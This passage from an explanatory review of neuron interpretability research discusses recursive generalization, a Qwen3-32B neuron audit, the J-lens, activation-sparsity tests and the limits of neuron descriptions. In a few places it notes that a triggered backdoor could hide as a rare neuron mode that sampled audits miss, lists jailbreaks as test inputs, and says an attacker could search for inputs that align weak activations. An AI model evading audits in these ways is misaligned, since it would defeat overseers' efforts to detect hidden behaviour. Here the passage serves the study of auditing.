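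The comparison is a good test of whether the network mixed concepts because it had too few neurons. If it did, another network of the same size, trained on the same images, should have mixed them too. Cammarata argues that the old architecture overloaded the later layers, and that weak interpretability tools made those layers look even worse than they were.

But "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's judgment, and the last layer of an image classifier is a favorable place to look for clean neurons. The original InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there and sorts images into 1,000 categories, so each category could have its own neuron. A language model has no such short list of things to recognize.

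Other evidence from image networks supports the opposite conclusion. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret. *Network Dissection* had shown that AlexNet's neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but apparently researchers can choose directions that are easier still. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so the result could be partly due to its architecture.

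Ruling out superposition would not show that each neuron represents a single concept, either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have enough neurons for all its concepts and still not align each concept with a single neuron.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts responding to something closely related as well, and then to something related to that. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy." Later in training it also responded to "diy," and eventually to "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Someone who saw only that the neuron responded to "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call it polysemantic.

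The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since done so, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least understandable neurons he could find. They too had spread into neighboring concepts.

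Under the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron because they rarely interfere. Many other combinations would work about as well, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings reveals almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, the other meanings should be close to the known ones. Cammarata also found that networks with fewer neurons use broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars.

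A variation on an earlier example shows why training might favor such groupings. Bricken and colleagues imagined a model with a single on/off neuron and text containing one of four equally common concepts. Suppose two concepts are kinds of car, always followed by "drove," and the other two are breeds of cat, always followed by "purred."

| The neuron fires on | Average loss |
|---|---|
| One kind of car | 0.48 |
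| One kind of car and one breed of cat | 0.69 |
| Both kinds of car | 0 |

Grouping the two kinds of car is clearly best. In the original example, a different token followed each concept, so every pair was equally good and the choice was arbitrary. The same training process can therefore produce sensible or arbitrary groups, depending on whether the data contains related things to group. Real text and images contain many natural categories, but the concepts in the toy model of superposition occurred independently, so the model had no such categories to merge them into.

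A weakness of the theory is that a long enough chain can connect almost anything. Home repair is close to "do it yourself," hardware stores are close to home repair, and so on. People also see connections that aren't there, as the annotators in the BERT study did with random directions. Records from training are better evidence than a plausible story about the finished neuron, because they can show whether "diy" came before "do it yourself." Researchers could also check how often people find equally good chains between items from different neurons.

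Even when the theory is right, it doesn't make a neuron's description much shorter. Nobody could predict from "iy" alone that the neuron fires on "do it yourself," or which other related phrases it fires on, so the description has to list them.

### An audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters:

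| Poles | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so even 2 to 4 percent is 66,000 to 131,000 poles that nobody understands yet.

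Cammarata contrasts these results with two from 2023: the median score of 0 out of 14 for neurons in a one-layer model, and the 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI's project found interpretable by its most generous measure. The figures are hard to compare because OpenAI's project tested how well a written description predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new audit estimates how many jobs a pole has. A pole can have one job that is hard to describe precisely.

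Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that fires positively on one subject and negatively on an unrelated one counts as two clean poles. If 90 percent of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one job at each pole, and many of those have a different job at each. Treating the poles separately makes sense because they add opposite vectors to the residual stream, but a figure of 90 percent for poles doesn't mean that 90 percent of neurons have one job.

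Cammarata describes the number as a rough guide and says he kept it because early readers felt lost without one. It depends on the layer, the audit's cutoff for weak activations, and what counts as one thing. In some sets of neurons he examined more closely, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small and he considered only strong activations. He thinks the number of functions a neuron has matters less than why it combines them.

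### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap start from a neuron's output, whereas most automated descriptions cover the text that makes it fire. Whatever the text, the neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed output vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap call it a "context-gated steering vector." A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behavior. Here the model itself adds the vector, and the context determines how much and with which sign.

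To find out what an output vector means, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced at Anthropic. An older method, the logit lens, treats a vector from any layer as if it were already in the coordinates of the last layer. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), this works near the output but often fails in earlier layers. The J-lens first translates the vector, using the matrix

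J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The derivative measures how a small change there affects the final stream at the same position or a later one, t′. E is the average over many positions and prompts. The lens then converts the result into token probabilities:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm function rescales the vector, W_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A researcher reads a neuron by using its output vector in place of h_ℓ, or the negated vector for the negative pole.

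Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. In the last layer, the first raises "John" and the second raises "Paul," but at the neuron's layer these roles are swapped. The neuron's output vector is (0, −2), so a negative activation adds a positive multiple of (0, 2). The J-lens converts (0, 2) to its last-layer equivalent, (2, 0), which gives "John." The logit lens interprets (0, 2) as if it were already in the last layer, which gives "Paul."

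The real "John" neuron is neuron 2,760 of layer 28 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Judging by the text that activates it, the neuron seems to combine computer security with the Bible, but it adds the word "John" in both cases, for the password cracker and for the Gospel author. Its automated description in the Transluce catalog doesn't mention John.

The J-lens averages over many contexts, so it can miss an effect that a vector has only in some of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that noise from some token positions distorts the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

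The lens is also limited because it describes vectors in words. Gurnee and colleagues present it as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they distinguish from a much larger amount of automatic processing. A neuron that contributes to the automatic processing might have no clear reading. Deciding whether the words in a reading belong together also takes judgment. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant, but cautions that it is easy to read too much into such results after the fact.

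### Does a neuron add two unrelated concepts at once?

An output vector could blend two unrelated concepts. If the vector that adds "John" also added "umbrella," other neurons would have to cancel "umbrella" whenever the model used the neuron for "John." Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once and found this in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

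The finding is consistent with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. But it suggests that the observation matters less than people thought, because a neuron can fire for unrelated reasons and still contribute one thing.

The reasons still matter for the replacement test, however, because nobody could predict the activation on a new text from the description "adds John" alone. The description would also need to mention password crackers, the Gospels, and anything else that activates the neuron. The neuron adds the same vector for both Johns, so the rest of the model has to determine which one the text is about.

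One percent is small for a single neuron but could add up across a model. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so if the rate applied to all of them on every token, as many as 4,600 could each be adding two unrelated concepts at once. Many of those contributions might be too weak to matter.

### Do meanings change from layer to layer?

Several earlier studies found that models seem to represent the same concept differently in different layers. If every layer used its own coordinates, researchers would need to reinterpret a neuron's output at each later layer, and they would find it hard to compare neurons in different layers.

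Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If the layers used very different coordinates, the same vector would have a different effect in its new place. They found instead that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In terms of the J-lens, this would mean that for an output vector w and two of these layers, ℓ and k,

J_ℓ w ≈ J_k w

The structure of the residual stream makes this plausible. Blocks only add to the stream, so a vector from layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a later block cancels it, but the rest of the sum can change a great deal. A classifier trained to find a concept in the stream at layer 10 might therefore fail at layer 20, even though the concept's vector has kept its meaning.

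If the finding is right, one interpretation of an output vector holds across most of the model, and it is easier to work out from the weights how neurons affect one another. But the vector's meaning is only approximately stable, and not in every layer, so small differences could add up over a long chain of neurons.

### Can a fact be both spread out and readable?

Single-neuron swaps failed in GPT-2 XL, but that left open whether each of the many neurons involved made a contribution that someone could describe. Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall facts and found that most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, although they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The model recalled facts by several routes, and the researchers could interpret each one.

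Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has a score of 2. Removing any one neuron only lowers the right answer's score from 5 to 4, so the model still answers correctly. It gets the answer wrong only after losing four of the five. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, although each does the same simple thing.

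Being related to a fact is a fairly low standard, though, because many of the neurons active on a question about the Gospels will have something to do with religion, whether or not they help produce the name. The evidence is stronger when researchers choose neurons by their effect on the answer, and stronger still when the neurons' descriptions predict which answers will change. The result is also discouraging for anyone trying to remove a fact from a model, because interpreting the neurons does not reduce the number they have to change.

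### Who decides what counts as one job?

The "John" neuron fires on at least two kinds of text but adds one word, so whether it has one job depends on whether a researcher counts its inputs or its outputs. Someone could also object that "John" isn't a single concept here, since the password cracker and the evangelist share only a name.

Tigges and colleagues, writing with Cammarata at Goodfire, accept that a neuron can count as monosemantic or polysemantic depending on what someone treats as one concept. They therefore group a neuron's activations by computational role, meaning which earlier parts of the network make it fire and how later parts use its output. Texts that seem unrelated may involve the same computation. This method relies less on a person's sense of what belongs together, although someone still has to decide how similar two computations must be to count as one. Even by this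 standard, they found that some neurons are polysemantic.

Their approach could count the "John" neuron differently. If one set of neurons activates it for password crackers and another for the Gospels, it might have two roles even though it has one output. Both ways of counting are useful. An auditor who wants to predict when a neuron will fire needs to know which kinds of text activate it, while someone who wants to change the model's answer mainly needs to know what the neuron adds.

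The 90 percent figure depends on choices such as whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing, though Cammarata says little depends on such details. Researchers will also find more connections if they look for them after seeing the text. Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron that an automated tool had reported as having unrelated jobs. On closer inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

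In that case the correction seems right, and Cammarata says that closer inspection of apparently unrelated jobs almost always ends this way. But if researchers reexamine only the neurons that look mixed, they will miss those wrongly labeled as clean. The "prime factors" neuron from the sparse-probing study could easily have been mislabeled as clean, since a single word fragment dominated its strongest activations.

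In an independent test, people would judge a random sample of poles by rules set in advance, without knowing which units were real neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to check the 90 percent figure.

### The reaction to the essay

One researcher called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

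In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Potts's criticism applies less to the retrained InceptionV1, an experiment that other people can inspect and repeat, than to the essay's claim that most of the remaining mixing in language models comes from recursive generalization. That claim has much less evidence, since it rests on preliminary audits and on the neurons that Cammarata has followed.

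Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right because they measure different things. A pole can have one function even if nobody has worked out how earlier neurons produce its activation or how later neurons use it.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but questions how far it extends. Outsiders don't know whether the methods apply to the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret, although the author expects that at least some of the work would carry over. The post also recalls that one purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate what models do in situations unlike their training data. A neuron that looks clean on ordinary text might respond to something else on text that the sample did not include, as the units in BERT did when researchers switched from Quora to Wikipedia.

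### What weak activations could hide

The audit's biggest problem may be how it treats weak activations, because superposition can also produce neurons that seem to respond to one concept when they fire strongly, as it did in the toy models by Elhage and colleagues. For example, a neuron could fire at strength 10 on its main concept and at strength 1 on each of 20 unrelated ones, with the main concept accounting for a fifth of its activations.

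| Activations examined | Share from the main concept | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|
| Those above half the maximum | 100% | 1 |
| The strongest 20 percent | 100% | 1 |
| The strongest 50 percent | 40% | Up to 21 |
| All | 20% | 21 |

Someone auditing this neuron by its strong activations would conclude that it represents one concept. The result also depends on whether the cutoff is a fraction of the maximum or a percentile. Activations above half the maximum show one concept, while the strongest half of activations show as many as 21.

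Recursive generalization and superposition make different predictions about weak activations. If neurons grow from one concept to its neighbors, even text that activates a neuron weakly should be related to its main concept. Superposition predicts a more arbitrary list of things that activate the neuron, like the one in the table. In Cammarata's examples of recursive generalization, a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to Trump, and the *Titanic* neuron fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He says that including weak activations tends to add related things to a neuron's list rather than make it unintelligible.

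Two chosen examples can't show which pattern is typical. Finding out would take a random sample of neurons, with text from the whole range of their activations, as in the 2023 ratings by Bricken and colleagues. And if the model's output hardly depends on weak activations, even an arbitrary mixture of text at those levels would make an explanation only slightly worse.

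## How much of a model's work do its strongest neuron activations do?

Tigges and colleagues tested how much a language model depends on weak activations by removing them. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks (the experts) instead of one large one. For each token, a router picks a few experts to run. Another expert, the shared expert, runs on every token.

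The experts that the router picks in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent. The strongest 320 differ from token to token, so this result doesn't show that the model could do without most of its neurons.

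The test left the attention blocks and the shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, including those in the shared expert. These figures imply that the shared expert has about 512 neurons per layer, so the model kept roughly 832 of 4,608 per layer. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model had to keep 12 percent of them, or about 553 per layer, to stay within the same rise in loss. That is more than the 320 it kept outside the shared expert in the earlier test, but the model can still do without nearly nine tenths of its active neurons on any one token.

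A better ranking might need even fewer neurons. The test ranks neurons by the size of their activations, but a neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector. An activation of 1 with an output vector of length 10 adds twice as much to the residual stream as an activation of 5 with an output vector of length 1.

### A smaller share but a larger number

To see whether the result holds for other models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9 percent limit. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that all their neurons run on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

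In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many neurons on each token.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
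|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share suggests that neurons in larger models are more specialized, which fits Cammarata's observation that larger networks divide the world into finer categories. But the number of neurons matters more to someone who wants to understand what a model did. At one minute per description, reading about the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take almost 4,800 hours, compared with about 230 hours for the smallest.

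Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, had found a similar trend using accuracy on multiple-choice and other tasks instead of loss. Larger models generally tolerated the removal of a larger share of their activations, although size alone did not determine how much. The researchers kept the largest activations that together made up a fraction p of a layer's total and set the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 90 percent of the total, so p = 0.9 keeps those two and removes the other three. They measured how large a share they could remove while the model kept at least 99 percent of its original accuracy.

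Goodfire may also have tested an unusually favorable kind of model. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used sparse probing to compare mixtures of experts with dense models. They found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic, and that the difference grew as the router used a smaller fraction of the experts.

One possible reason is that the router has already sorted the tokens. If an expert receives only computer code, its neurons will look specialized in code no matter what they respond to. In two mixtures of experts, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on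 what the token is. inneratom-ai has not yet run this comparison on that model.

### Grouping activations by circuit

Even if a model relies mainly on strong activations, a neuron could fire strongly on too many unrelated things for a short description to cover. To check whether this happens, Tigges and colleagues grouped activations by computational role, as mentioned earlier. Each time a neuron fires, they trace a small circuit from the earlier parts of the network that activated it to the later neurons that used its output. Activations with similar circuits form a group called a mode.

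Suppose a neuron fires on a ski report from Aspen and on a history of Denver. If the same earlier neurons activate it both times and the same later neurons use its output, the two activations belong to one mode, even though the subjects differ. *NeuronScope* instead splits a neuron's activations by the meaning of the text, so it could separate the ski report from the history. It could also group two passages on the same subject even if they involve different computations.

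Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. The rest had a few modes that mattered, which the researchers could tell apart. In one of their examples, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado," so the connection may come from spelling rather than meaning.

A dominant mode helps someone who wants to know what a neuron usually does. It's less useful to an auditor looking for hidden behavior, because a backdoor that needs a special trigger would appear as a rare mode, if it appeared at all. If a mode accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 100 of them has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. The mode's average causal effect would also be tiny, even if it did serious damage when the trigger appeared.

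### What the description tests compare

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then tested whether other models could predict a neuron's behavior from the descriptions.

In the first test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions therefore contain real information about when the neurons fire, since a judge with an irrelevant description could do little better than guess.

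But random text cannot show whether a description is precise. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado and its description is "places in the United States." Few random passages mention American places, so the judge would rarely be wrong. A better comparison would use passages about Utah or Wyoming, which fit the description but don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues give a similar example of a neuron that fires on pets but is described as "animal."

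A judge that is 95 percent accurate can also produce many false alarms when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of the passages where the neuron fires and 5 percent of the rest. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

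The second test, the simulation described earlier, is more demanding because the predictions have to restore the model's output after the researchers remove the neuron. However, the 73 percent score is a share of only the damage that the researchers considered restorable. If 80 percent of the damage were restorable, for example, the simulation would have repaired about 58 percent of the total.

The simulation also covers only passages where the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are easier to describe precisely. But the sparsity test kept the largest activations in each layer, which are not necessarily extreme for the neurons that produced them. If a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6 while most others in its layer stay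 below 1, the test will keep it on nearly every token. A description of its most extreme activations would explain little of what it does the rest of the time.

In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result can't be due to a weak comparison, and it shows that the descriptions identify something that makes the neurons fire. The descriptions could still be incomplete, because text about Colorado could make the Colorado neuron fire at record strength without revealing that it also fires on tornadoes.

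### What a small rise in loss can hide

The loss on a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens, so a small rise could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse predictions in a few places.

Suppose a model's average loss is 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 percent for the right token. A rise of 2.9 percent brings the loss to 2.058. If the damage is spread evenly, the typical probability falls to 12.8 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. The average loss would be the same if all the damage fell on one token in 100, but the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8. The probability of the right token would then become about 330 times smaller, falling from 90 percent to 0.3 percent, for example.

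A small rise in loss can represent a lot of lost capability, even when the damage is spread evenly. Bushnaq makes this argument about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last, so Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss as the damaged one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had proposed this measure. It reported that replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million learned features raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

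For illustration, suppose the loss of a well-trained model follows

loss = 1.7 + a / C^0.15

where C is the computing power used in training and a is a constant. The term 1.7 stands for the part of text that no model can predict. A rise of 2.9 percent then has very different costs for a strong model and a weak one:

| Original loss | Loss after removal | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
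| 3.0 | 3.087 | 65% of the original |
| 2.0 | 2.058 | 31% of the original |

The exact percentages depend on the formula, and a commenter who largely agrees with Bushnaq notes that the right curve for a real model is hard to find. But if the general shape is right, a fixed limit of 2.9 percent is looser for larger models, which usually have lower loss. Under a limit based on computing power, even more neurons would have to be kept in the large models that inneratom-ai tested.

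A participant in Bushnaq's discussion suggests that the loss might understate the damage, because GPT-4 might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right with 95 percent of its circuits destroyed. Much of ordinary text is easy to predict from grammar and common phrases, and only a small share of tokens require a model's rarer abilities.

Results on specific tasks support this concern. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the share of activations they could remove varied widely by task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole passage gradually instead of writing one token after another, they could remove 83 percent on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, but only 51 percent on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. A user who saw only the average would not know that the second ability is much more fragile.

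They also found that removing more activations from a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length tended to make its answers longer, an effect that accuracy on short answers would not reveal. On a test of general knowledge, many answers therefore exceeded the length limit, and the model's score fell sharply.

Some activations matter even though they are close to zero. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examines a small group of neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs. When a neuron's summed input is negative, a smoothed ReLU still gives a small output. Blocking only these small outputs in this group harmed the model's grammar far more than blocking them in random neurons, and much more than a control intervention that caused a similar overall loss of predictive accuracy.

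Tigges and colleagues seem to have run into a related problem. Part of their sparsity analysis is about restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where both of a SwiGLU neuron's sums are negative. These activations are usually small, so keeping only the strongest activations would remove most of them, however much they contribute to reasoning.

### Unusual text and the unexplained remainder

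All these results also depend on the text that the researchers used. testingthewaters suggests several unusual kinds of text on which to try Goodfire's methods:

- sequences with an invented pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt
- random words strung together
- rare tokens and phrases known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents to which training gave special emphasis
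- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The post reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the methods fail on such text. But they might, because neurons specialize in things that were common in training. On an invented pattern, perhaps no neuron fires strongly on the relevant feature, and the model has to combine weak activations. Researchers could check this by running the sparsity test separately on each kind of text and reporting the worst results as well as the average.

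testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard for an explanation: it should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. Many neuron descriptions might fail this standard on ordinary text. Anyone can see that a passage is about Colorado without knowing that the Colorado neuron fired. The description becomes more useful when the neuron fires on a passage that doesn't seem to be about Colorado, which is also where a sample of ordinary text provides the least evidence that the description is right.

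The weak activations are still unexplained, which leaves a gap in a global explanation. In each layer of Goodfire's model, 3,776 expert neurons per token fall below the cutoff. Suppose each adds a vector of length 0.1 to the residual stream. Their sum has a length of about 6 if the vectors point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel out, but 378 if they all point the same way. A small rise in loss on ordinary text suggests that the sum usually matters little, but it doesn't rule out an unusual input that makes many of these vectors point the same way. An attacker could search for such an input.

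Developers could avoid this problem by letting people use only the pruned model, in which the weak activations really are zero. The 2.9 percent rise in loss would then measure how much worse the pruned model performs than the original, instead of how much the explanation leaves out. An auditor would no longer have to explain the weak activations of the expert neurons, but would still need descriptions of the shared expert and of every strong activation, including those in rare modes.

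## If every description were right, would they add up to the model?

Mechanistic interpretability usually takes for granted that complex computations in a network come from combining simpler ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among the field's core assumptions. Even if it is true, descriptions of the simpler computations may not add up to a description of the network. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, complained that analyzing every neuron reveals little about a network's overall mechanism. One concern is that real descriptions are slightly wrong, and small errors can matter more in combination than they do one at a time. Another is that even exact descriptions leave out how the parts fit together.

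### Good parts, bad whole

Take two neurons with the activations

h₁ = 3s + a
h₂ = 3s + b

where s, a and b vary independently and each has a variance of 1. Each neuron's variance is 3² + 1 = 10. Someone who notices only s describes both neurons as "3s." That explains 9/10 of each neuron's variance, and its correlation with the real activations is about 0.95, which would have been an excellent score in OpenAI's catalog.

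Now let the next layer subtract one neuron from the other:

h₁ − h₂ = a − b

The descriptions predict 3s − 3s = 0 on every input, so they explain none of the output, which comes entirely from the 10 percent they left out.

Descriptions can also explain a sum of neurons better than they explain any one of them. If the next layer adds up ten such neurons, each with its own independent leftover, the result is 30s plus ten leftovers. Its variance is 900 + 10 = 910, and the descriptions explain 900/910 of it, or about 99 percent.

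The descriptions are equally good in both cases, so single-neuron scores cannot settle whether the whole account is any good. It depends on the weights. If the output is the sum of wᵢhᵢ, the share explained is

9(Σwᵢ)² / (9(Σwᵢ)² + Σwᵢ²)

For the difference between two neurons, the weights are 1 and −1, so their sum, Σwᵢ, is zero. If the signs of the weights were random, (Σwᵢ)² would equal Σwᵢ² on average, and the descriptions would be about as accurate combined as they are individually. But training doesn't set the signs at random, and it may well produce weights that cancel whatever two neurons share.

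The good result for ten neurons also depends on the leftovers being independent. If all ten had the same leftover c, the sum would be 30s + 10c, and the descriptions would again explain only 90 percent. This could realistically happen when one language model writes all the descriptions from the same kind of text, because it may overlook the same thing in many neurons.

A rule for combining neurons therefore has to account for the later weights. Hornischer and Leitgeb represent each neuron by the list of its activations on a sample of inputs, and a group of neurons by the sum of their lists. For h₁ and h₂ the sum is 6s + a + b, which mostly reflects s, but the next layer uses only a − b. Their method would reveal a − b only if someone applied it to the later neuron that computes this difference.

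### A processor, one transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried part-by-part analysis on a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods. In one experiment, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn. A little under half of the removals had no effect, and a similar number stopped all three games. The rest stopped only one or two.

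A transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* does some simple operation, such as part of an addition, that the other two games happened not to need, so calling it a *Donkey Kong* transistor would be misleading. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

The comparison with neural networks has limits. A processor is a general-purpose machine whose behavior comes largely from the program it runs, whereas a network's abilities are in its weights. A chip also breaks more easily than a network, which usually worsens gradually as it loses neurons. And the study applied its methods rather mechanically, without the cycle of guessing and testing that a good researcher would use.

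None of these objections helps much with composition, though. Each transistor can be described briefly and correctly as a switch. Those descriptions and the wiring diagram are enough to run the games, which is how the simulation worked. This account of the chip would pass the replacement test perfectly, but it wouldn't explain how the chip runs *Donkey Kong*. To understand that, people need the levels in between, where transistors form logic gates and gates form adders and memory.

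### What a list of neurons leaves out

Some of a transformer's computation involves no neurons, so a list of connections between neurons can't fully describe its wiring. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with one attention head and no MLP block, which means it had no neurons to describe. The model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

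The head's QK circuit determines how much attention each number gets, and its OV circuit determines what the head passes on from the numbers it attends to. Gross and colleagues found that the QK circuit favors larger numbers, with attention growing about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1, and that the OV circuit copies the numbers attended to. If the input is 10, 20, 60 and 61, then 61 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 60 gets nearly all the rest. Neither circuit finds the maximum on its own, but the model answers correctly because 61 gets the most attention and the head copies it most strongly.

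In a model with neurons, attention also determines which information from earlier tokens reaches them. "Fires when the subject of the sentence is plural" could describe a neuron perfectly and still leave out the attention heads that found the subject.

Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each block to keep its overall size about the same, so one neuron's effect depends on all the others. Suppose a neuron adds 5 in some direction, and the model then divides the stream by its length. If nothing else is in the stream, the result in that direction is 1. If another neuron has added 12 at right angles, the length is 13 and the result is 5/13, or about 0.38, even though the first neuron still added 5.

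Descriptions of single neurons also leave out how neurons interact. Neurons in the same layer don't feed into one another, but a neuron in a later layer responds to their sum, just as the XOR network's output depended on both A and B. The number of possible interactions grows very quickly across layers. Llama-3.1-8B has about 15 quadrillion chains of three neurons in different layers. Most of these surely don't matter, but single-neuron descriptions don't show which ones do.

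Redundancy can hide a part's role as well, as in the earlier example of five neurons that all supported the same answer.

### When the meaning is in the sum

Descriptions of a layer's neurons can completely leave out what the layer does, as in the case of a small network that does arithmetic. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that add numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP block and what comes out, but not how its 512 neurons turn one into the other.

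Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's input rises and falls like a wave as a + b increases. The wave has a frequency k and a starting angle φ, and the neuron's output weights follow a wave with twice that angle. For each candidate answer c, the neurons with frequency k add up to an approximation of

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c = a + b, the correct answer. The left-hand side is the area under a curve, and one can approximate such an area with many thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle.

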